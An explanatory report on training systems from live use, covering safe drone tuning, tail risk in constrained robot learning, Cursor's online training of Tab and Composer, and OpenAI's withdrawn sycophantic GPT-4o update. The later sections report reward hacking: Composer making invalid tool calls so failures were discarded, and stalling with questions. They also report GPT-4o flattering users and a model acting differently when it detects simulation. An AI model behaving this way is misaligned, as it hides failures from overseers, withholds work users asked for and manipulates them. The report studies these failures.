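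Suppose B scores 3. The model becomes more certain about settings near B, and its prediction for C might change to 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.9. C's lower bound is now 0.8, so C joins the safe set. If B had scored close to 0, C would have stayed out.

Berkenkamp and colleagues gave the algorithm 10,000 pairs of settings to choose from, including some that would certainly make the drone crash. It started from a pair that was stable but performed poorly. It stayed close to that pair for the first three flights, then tried more distant pairs to widen the safe set, and eventually concentrated on the best settings. In 30 flights, the drone never used a pair that scored below the threshold, and the final controller reached the target quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 0.1, where the model was least certain, which would have made the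 drone unstable on its first flight.

This caution also means that SafeOpt may never find a better controller on the far side of an unsafe region, because it moves outwards from settings known to be safe. How much caution is worthwhile depends on how much damage a crash would do. If a crash only wastes a test run, a method that allows a few crashes can explore more widely and may find better settings.

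### What the safety guarantee assumes

Thirty safe flights are weak evidence on their own, because even a controller that failed on 9% of flights would have about a 6% chance of completing all 30 without a failure. Most of the confidence in the controller's safety therefore has to come from the mathematics.

In a longer follow-up, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, prove that every setting the algorithm tries is safe with a probability that the user chooses, such as 99%. The proof assumes that the starting settings really are safe and that very large measurement errors are extremely rare. It also needs a large enough β:

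β = *B* + 4*R*√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here *B* limits how irregularly the score can vary with the settings, *R* describes the measurement noise, γ measures how much the trials so far could have revealed, and δ is the accepted probability of trying anything unsafe.

The team did not use this formula in their flights because it can make the algorithm too cautious to be practical. They explain that a constant β roughly limits the risk on each flight, not the risk over all flights together. A normally distributed score has about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below its prediction. If all 30 flights had used settings at the edge of the safe set, each with an independent 2.3% risk, the chance of at least one unsafe flight would have been about 50%. Settings well inside the safe set carry much less risk.

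Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested this shortcut on a simulated problem. SafeOpt tried something unsafe in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with a constant β, and in none when they calculated β from a valid formula. But they gave the formula the true value of *B*, which they knew only because they had made up the problem. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that engineers cannot currently work out a limit for *B* from what they know about a machine. They argue that nobody can ensure an algorithm is safe in practice as long as its safety depends on *B*.

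Their alternative needs only a limit on how fast the score can change and a limit on the measurement error. Suppose a setting's measured score is 3, the error is at most 0.5, and the score can't change by more than 10 for each unit of *k*₁. Then every setting within 0.25 units must have a true score of at least 3 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 0. Engineers can sometimes get such limits from physics or a detailed simulation. They can't safely get them from test flights, because those flights would already have to be safe.

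Other researchers have kept the original approach and tried to repair it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates *B* and deliberately errs on the high side. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) deals with occasional very large measurement errors. In simulated tests with such errors, the older algorithms tried unsafe settings and the new one did not. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimisation to tune real hardware, and found that the field still lacks standard test problems, which makes all these methods difficult to compare.

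Even with a correct β, the algorithm can avoid only the dangers that its safety score measures. In the follow-up, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a different controller and used one score, how closely the drone followed its target position, to measure both performance and safety. The drone had a serious crash. Aggressive settings kept it close to its target, so the algorithm classed them as safe, but they also amplified measurement noise. The team added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm then stayed within both this limit and the original safety limit.

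### Why a limit on average cost permits disasters

SafeOpt suits controllers with a few adjustable numbers. A neural network may have millions, so researchers often use constrained reinforcement learning instead, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The total cost of an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, is

*C* = Σₜ *c*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *c* is the cost of taking action *a*ₜ in situation *x*ₜ. The learner looks for a policy that will

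maximise E[total reward] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

where E is the average over many episodes and *d* is the cost limit. *SteinGate* (2026) explains the weakness of this rule, which is that a policy can balance rare catastrophes against a large number of safe runs.

Suppose the cost is the damage in euros, and the average cost must not exceed €1 per attempt. A policy that scratches the gripper every time, causing €1.10 of damage, exceeds the limit. A policy that destroys a €10,000 arm once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise does no damage meets the limit, because its average cost is exactly €1.

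A stricter rule limits the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a limit of this kind. Over the worst 1% of attempts, the policy that destroys the arm costs an average of €100, compared with €1.10 for the one that scratches the gripper. A €5 limit would therefore reject the policy that destroys the arm. But this rule also allows disasters if they are rare enough. If the policy destroyed the arm only once in a million attempts, the worst 1% would cost €1 on average, well below the limit.

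Ordinary constrained methods may fail to reduce these worst cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines 38 training runs, covering four types of constraint, on a task that involved navigating among many hazards. Tightening the constraints did not solve the problem. Results differed across the study's other navigation and movement tasks, so the weakness may depend on the task.

The learner also has to estimate the average damage from its own experience. If one attempt in 10,000 destroys the arm, 1,000 training attempts have about a 90% chance of including no such accident. The measured damage is then zero, and the learner has no data from which to learn to avoid the accident. An accident would provide that data but destroy the arm.

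### Takeover and recovery on real robots

Engineers therefore add safeguards that work regardless of what the robot has learned. A force limit, for example, can make an arm stop or yield when it presses too hard. An operator can also take over and correct the robot, as in RECAP. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, HIL-SERL, that also learns from such corrections. Learning from corrections works well, but the operator has to watch throughout training, gets tired and reacts more slowly at some times than at others.

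AutoSERL replaces the operator with rules based on one human demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the system moves it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean returning to an earlier part of the path. If the robot gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. When the starting position is always the same, the system permanently turns off these interventions once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten of them.

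Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks, including inserting a USB plug and hanging up a spoon. After eight minutes of training on the USB task, the robot succeeded in all 50 test attempts. A system that started with 20 demonstrations but had no interventions succeeded in 20 of 50. AutoSERL reached a 100% success rate in no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks.

The rules protect the robot mainly by keeping it near a path that avoided obstacles during the demonstration. They protect it less if someone has since put a cup in the way, so they suit a fixed workbench better than a kitchen.

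### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

If a robot with a fixed policy has the same probability *p* of causing damage in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without damage is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit *p*₀, an engineer needs enough trials without damage that (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Trials without damage | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
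|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a robot completes every trial without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Reaching a limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. AutoSERL's 50 successes in 50 trials are impressive for eight minutes of training, but they are still compatible with a failure rate of around 1 in 20.

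Such claims are much harder to support when the robot keeps learning. Suppose engineers test ten successive versions of a policy in 300 trials each and see no damage. Only 300 of these 3,000 trials tested the version now in use, so the engineers can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. From all 3,000 trials, they can claim that the average failure rate of the ten versions is no more than about 1 in 1,000, but nine perfect versions and a last one that fails once in 100 trials would have that same average.

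Engineers could reasonably combine results from similar successive versions of the robot if they had separate evidence that updates don't make it more dangerous. Similarity alone isn't enough, because small changes can matter a lot. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that changing one of the quadrotor's settings by as little as 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly change its performance.

If engineers choose a version of a policy because of its clean record, that record can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose every version has a 1% chance of damage in each trial, and engineers keep updating the policy until a version completes 300 trials without damage. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so after 20 versions there is a 63% chance that at least one has passed, even though it is no safer than the others. New trials of that version, with the number fixed beforehand, would give an unbiased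 estimate of its damage rate.

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking a robot as it changes instead of testing it at one point, in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment. They propose measures including a safety-regression rate, which tracks whether updates make the robot less safe. They also want each update to pass a safety check before the robot adopts it. Both ideas could catch a bad update early, but neither gives engineers more trials of each version. If a robot makes 300 attempts a day and updates every night, engineers never have more than 300 attempts from the version in use, though they could collect more by updating it less often.

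### Hidden failures and different conditions

Operator takeovers make a safety record harder to interpret, just as they do a success rate. Suppose one version completes 3,000 trials without damage, but operators take over in 60 of them. Without the takeovers, damage would have occurred in between 0 and 2% of trials, depending on how many takeovers prevented it. If only three did, the rate would have been 1 in 1,000.

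Engineers can't reasonably let the robot continue alone to find out whether a takeover was necessary, as they can with shirts, if the likely result is a broken arm or an injured person. A cautious analyst would count every takeover as a failure, which gives an upper limit of about 2.5% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. This probably overstates the danger, since operators sometimes step in too early. Replaying the takeovers in simulation might show which were necessary, if the simulation is accurate enough.

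Automatic recovery can hide failures in the same way. Liu and colleagues avoided this by turning off all of AutoSERL's interventions during testing, which is the right way to test what the policy has learned. If the interventions will stay on when people use the robot, engineers should also test the complete system and record how often it intervenes. Results from tests with one operator per robot are also weak evidence of how the system will perform in a warehouse where one person watches ten robots.

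Trials also have to match the conditions in which people will use the robot. Suppose a delivery robot falls once in 10,000 trips on dry floors and once in 50 on wet ones. If it is tested only on dry floors, it has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trips without falling, which would seem to show that it falls less than once in 1,000 trips. But if a tenth of its real trips are on wet floors, it will fall about once in 480 trips overall, more than twice that rate. A designed test that included wet floors could reveal the problem much sooner, because 150 trips on them have a 95% chance of producing at least one fall.

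A modest change in conditions can make safe settings unsafe. In another experiment in the follow-up, the quadrotor flew in a circle, and aggressive settings that were safe at 1 metre per second became unsafe at higher speeds. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore raised the speed gradually, each time choosing the highest speed at which the model could identify safe settings, and reached 1.8 metres per second within the safety limits. Engineers can control a drone's speed, but they have less control over worn motors, drifting sensors and new surroundings, which Nguyen and colleagues list among the changes a robot will meet over years of use.

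## A coding assistant trained on its live users

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, and trains some of those models on how users respond to their output. A bad suggestion usually does far less harm than a crashed drone, but the models make hundreds of millions of predictions a day, and they learn from people who are trying to get their own work done. Most of the public details come from two posts on Cursor's website, and neither includes the data an outsider would need to check its claims.

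### When to show nothing

Tab is Cursor's code completion system. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit. If its confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

Even a perfect model couldn't always predict what a programmer will do next, and wrong guesses are distracting, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, the rival assistant GitHub Copilot used a separate filter to decide this, according to an outside analysis that Jain cites. The filter computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the model itself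 to decide when to make no suggestion, so they built that decision into its reward.

In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion only when its estimate of the chance of acceptance is above that threshold. The engineers can move the threshold by changing the two rewards. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, for example, would make it 10%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

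The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54. Jain does not say whether the company randomly assigned users to the two models.

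Like a bandit algorithm, Tab can get stuck after a bad start, because users can't react to suggestions they don't see. For example, it might wrongly stop making suggestions to people who write in a rare programming language.

### The policy gradient, and how old data can mislead it

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model chooses its actions with some randomness, and training makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and actions that earned a negative reward less likely. The size and direction of each adjustment come from

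∇*J*(θ) = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) × *R*(*s*, *a*)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *J* is its average reward, π is the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward. The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in θ that increases a quantity fastest. E is the average over the situations that users bring and the actions that the current policy takes in them.

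Suppose the model can show one of two completions in a given situation. Users accept the first 40% of the time and the second 35%, so the average rewards are 0.15 and 0.10. Let *q* be the probability that the model shows the first. Under the formula, each record of the first completion pushes *q* up by its reward divided by *q*, and each record of the second pushes *q* down by its reward divided by 1 − *q*. When the data come from the current policy, the two completions appear with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, which cancel these divisions on average. The average push is therefore 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 upwards, so the model shifts towards the better completion.

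Now suppose that *q* has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, but training continues on the old data, in which the two completions were equally common. The average push becomes

0.5 × 0.15/0.8 − 0.5 × 0.10/0.2 ≈ −0.16

The model would move towards the worse completion. A real update changes the policy much less than this, so slightly old data do less harm. Engineers can also correct for the difference by weighting each record by the action's new probability divided by its old one, but this adds noise, as inverse probability weights do for bandits.

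Cursor therefore gives users each new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, and collects fresh data from it. Jain reports that releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Fresh data may also help a model keep its other skills, as the experiments on forgetting found, but Cursor says it uses fresh data because of the mathematics of the policy gradient.

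### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can read files, edit code and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how Cursor trains it on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates all of the model's weights. Engineers then run the new version on a set of tests and release it if they find no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

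*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes one of these tests, CursorBench, as a collection of tasks from the company's own engineering sessions. The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Because every checkpoint gets the same tasks, the benchmark can reveal a loss of skill that a change in users' requests might hide, but it can't show how thousands of people in other companies will react.

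Live use comes late in Composer's training, after large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, explained why in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, so the system can compare good and bad attempts directly. With a live user, the model gets only one attempt. If it fails, it is difficult to tell whether the model did badly or the task was very hard.

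Users also won't give much feedback on a model they don't want to use, so Composer has to be good before it can learn this way. Robots that learn from their own attempts have the same problem. A strange answer in live use also wastes a customer's time, not just computing time as in simulation. Live training, which Dzhulgakov compared to running A/B tests, is an A/B test only if the company randomly assigns users to versions and compares the versions.

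### What the A/B test adds

Cursor reported an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The training log alone is not enough to establish that the new version caused these changes. It records checkpoints one after another, while the users and their tasks also change. If programmers keep more edits at weekends, for example, a checkpoint released on Saturday will look better than Friday's even if the two are identical. The training score can also change because engineers changed the reward. An A/B test avoids these problems because both versions run at the same time, with users assigned at random.

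However, Jackson and colleagues leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the result, including sample sizes, confidence intervals, the length of the test and how users were split between the versions. They also don't explain whether the percentages are relative changes. If they are, and 10% of interactions with the old version led to a dissatisfied follow-up, the new rate would be about 9.7%. Each group would then need over 70,000 independent interactions for the difference to be twice its standard error. Cursor could easily collect that many, but interactions with the same user are not independent, so 70,000 from a few hundred people would be much weaker evidence.

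The test also can't separate the effects of the different parts of the change. People may complain less because they wait less rather than because the code is better. The test doesn't show that live training works better than the same effort spent on simulation, either. That comparison would require a third group whose model had received more simulated training instead.

A better model may do worse in an A/B test if users adapt to it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 users of each model first ask for help with a routine email. Both models succeed, meaning they produce a usable draft, 90% of the time. The new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages its users to try something harder next.

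| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests: routine / difficult | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Success on all second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is as good as the old one on routine requests and much better on difficult ones, but its overall success rate is lower because it gets a larger share of difficult ones. The A/B test correctly measures how often each model succeeds on the requests it receives, but not which model is better at the same requests. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the success rate on each kind. For Composer, this would help show whether users complained less because the agent had improved or because they had stopped giving it difficult work.

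A model could also learn to steer users towards easier requests, which Li describes as a form of reward hacking. A test may miss a real improvement at first if users have learned from the old model not to ask for what the new one does well.

### Failures that vanish from the record

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned a simpler way to avoid negative rewards, which was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A tool call is an instruction in a fixed format that Composer must use to read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer received no negative reward for those tasks.

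This could happen even though a discarded example gives the model no reward. When valid attempts at a hard task usually fail, training makes them less likely. Other responses must then become more likely, and broken calls are among the few that training never discourages.

An invented example shows how this can affect the data. Suppose a model gets 1,000 tasks and succeeds on 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half. It then learns to make a broken call on every hard task, which ends the attempt.

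| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 500 easy tasks | 450 | 450 |
| Successes on 500 hard tasks | 50 | 0 (all discarded) |
| Success rate in the record | 50% | 90% |
| Success rate for users | 50% | 45% |

The measured success rate rises by 40 points while users get slightly less help. In the shirt-folding example, an engineer's filter removed most of the difficult garments. Here the learner's actions determine which results the filter removes, and training rewards it for getting bad ones removed. More data would not help, since another million tasks would go through the same filter. Random assignment wouldn't help either if the analyst applied the filter to both groups, because the A/B test would then show a success rate of 90% for the new version and 50% for the old.

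An analyst who included the broken calls in the total would be much harder to fool. Even without knowing how the 500 missing attempts ended, the analyst could say that the true success rate was between 45% and 95%. A range that wide is a clear warning, and so is a sudden rise in the share of discarded examples.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. A similar problem can arise when training ignores attempts that run past a length limit, because the model is then not penalized for running over. Cursor's technical report cites a study in which ignoring these attempts made answers lengthen too quickly. In small tests for Composer 2, the team saw no benefit from ignoring them, so it kept them in the training data.

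### Questions in place of risky edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This second exploit was harder to recognise because asking is often good behaviour, and Cursor wants the agent to do it when a request is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the rate of editing fell sharply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

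They don't give the formula, but a simple one would produce the same behaviour. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 45% chance of being kept then has an expected score of −0.1, so the model does better by asking. Asking is sensible if the answer raises the chance to 70%, which makes the edit's expected score 0.4. But if the chance stays at 45%, the model can keep asking forever without penalty. If each question scored −0.2, the model would do better to make the edit.

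Tab also earns 0 for doing nothing. That reward suits Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but it fails for an agent because someone who has asked it to fix a bug needs it to do something.

Some outcome measures would make the avoidance look like progress. Suppose an agent gets 60 routine requests, where users keep 95% of its edits, and 40 risky ones, where they keep 45%. If it edits every time, users keep 75 edits out of 100. If it edits on the routine requests and only asks questions on the risky ones, they keep 57 out of 60. The share of edits that users keep rises from 75% to 95%, but they keep 18 fewer edits. The post doesn't specify whether Cursor's first A/B measure is a share like this or a count per request.

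Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work notice when something goes wrong, so every attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is reasonable for broken tool calls and endless questions, which annoy people quickly, but much weaker for mistakes that users enjoy.

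### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

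OpenAI trained a candidate model on several kinds of reward, tested it and then released it as a single update, whereas Cursor trains continuously. The tests included a small A/B test, which used measures such as ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Its results suggested that users liked the new model, which also did generally well on OpenAI's standard test questions.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Because the automated tests and A/B results were good, the company released the update despite its testers' vague unease, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered overruling the testers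 the biggest mistake.

OpenAI had no proof that the ratings alone caused the problem. It often tests small changes separately before combining them, and each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself. The problem may have come from an interaction between them, as with the robot that can't pick up a towel in dim light. OpenAI did test the combined model before release, but its measures were poorly suited to detecting the problem.

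A larger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose 12% of flattering answers and 10% of honest ones get a thumbs-up. The standard error of the two-point difference is about 0.44 points with 10,000 independent answers in each group, and about 0.04 with a million in each. The company would become more certain that people approve of flattery, but it would not learn whether the answers helped them. A sound experimental design does not correct a poor outcome measure, and the problem is worse when the learner trains on much the same measure, because its reward and the test then share a flaw.

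Feedback can also come too early to reveal a problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may like an answer that encourages them to quit their job, but months later regret following it. Composer has a similar problem, because it usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An edit that introduces a security flaw may look fine until long after the training cycle has ended. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help with flaws that users can see when the task ends, but not with those that appear later.

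### Whether live users should be the test environment

The companies' best argument is that nobody can simulate users well. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, and that any model of a user introduces errors. Cassano adds that Composer can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behaves differently there. Training on real use avoids both problems. OpenAI likewise argues that real use reveals subtle problems its tests miss, and the sycophancy in its own case did become clear within about two days of the full release. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people may have encountered the problem before the company fixed it.

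Even an accurate simulation of what users want would also leave out the interests of other people. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a system from Princeton researchers that turns every reply from a user into a training signal. In one test, a language model played a student who wanted help with homework without getting caught using AI. The assistant's score rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight training steps, but a real teacher might well call this a failure.

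Cursor does ask users whether it may train on their data. Its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that the company will not train on a customer's data if Privacy Mode is on, but may use code, prompts and editing actions to train its models if the mode is off. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Cursor will not train on what people enter unless they explicitly agree, they report it to the company, or the system flags it for a security review. Continued use of the site counts as accepting changes to the policy.

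People may not fully understand this choice. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, Martisiute writes that she allowed training by accident. This is one person's experience, published by a company that sells privacy services, but the mistake seems easy to make. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the UK's environment department, rules out the standard mode for government work because that mode collects so much data.

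Other companies handle consent differently. Under a 2026 change to GitHub's terms, affiliates can train AI on users' data unless those users opt out, but the change excludes Copilot's business and enterprise customers (GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026)). Zed, a rival editor, says it stores a conversation only if the user chooses to rate a response. This gives clearer consent but less data, and people who rate responses may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Cursor's training data probably also under-represent the way companies write code, because Defra notes that business accounts have Privacy Mode on by default, while people on free and individual plans must choose it.

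Agreeing to let a company use your data is also different from agreeing to be part of an experiment. Privacy Mode controls what Cursor may do with a programmer's code, but not which checkpoint the programmer receives. Patients in a trial can usually learn what the treatments are and when the study will end, while a programmer using Composer may get several versions in one day. This usually matters little, because people can undo a bad edit. It matters more when the code runs a hospital's booking system, because the hospital's patients haven't agreed to take part.

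Frequent releases also make review harder. A five-hour cycle allows about 144 checkpoints in a 30-day month. If each one had a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such release in a month would be about 76%. Frequent releases let engineers replace a faulty version quickly, and each update may be small. But small losses can add up if engineers compare each checkpoint only with the one before. If the tests can't detect a drop of 0.1 points, 144 such drops could lower the score by about 14 points.

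Neither of Cursor's posts gives a threshold at which the company would withdraw a checkpoint or stop training. OpenAI came closer to a stopping rule in its response to the GPT-4o episode. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good, and to add an opt-in early testing phase. The decision to block a release still depends on OpenAI's judgement, because the company gave no numbers and no outside reviewer has to agree.

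Cursor could detect slow changes by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on an old checkpoint for several months. It would compare them with everyone else on outcomes that the reward doesn't measure, such as bugs that appear weeks later. Those users would probably have a worse assistant, and the company would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would end the comparison.
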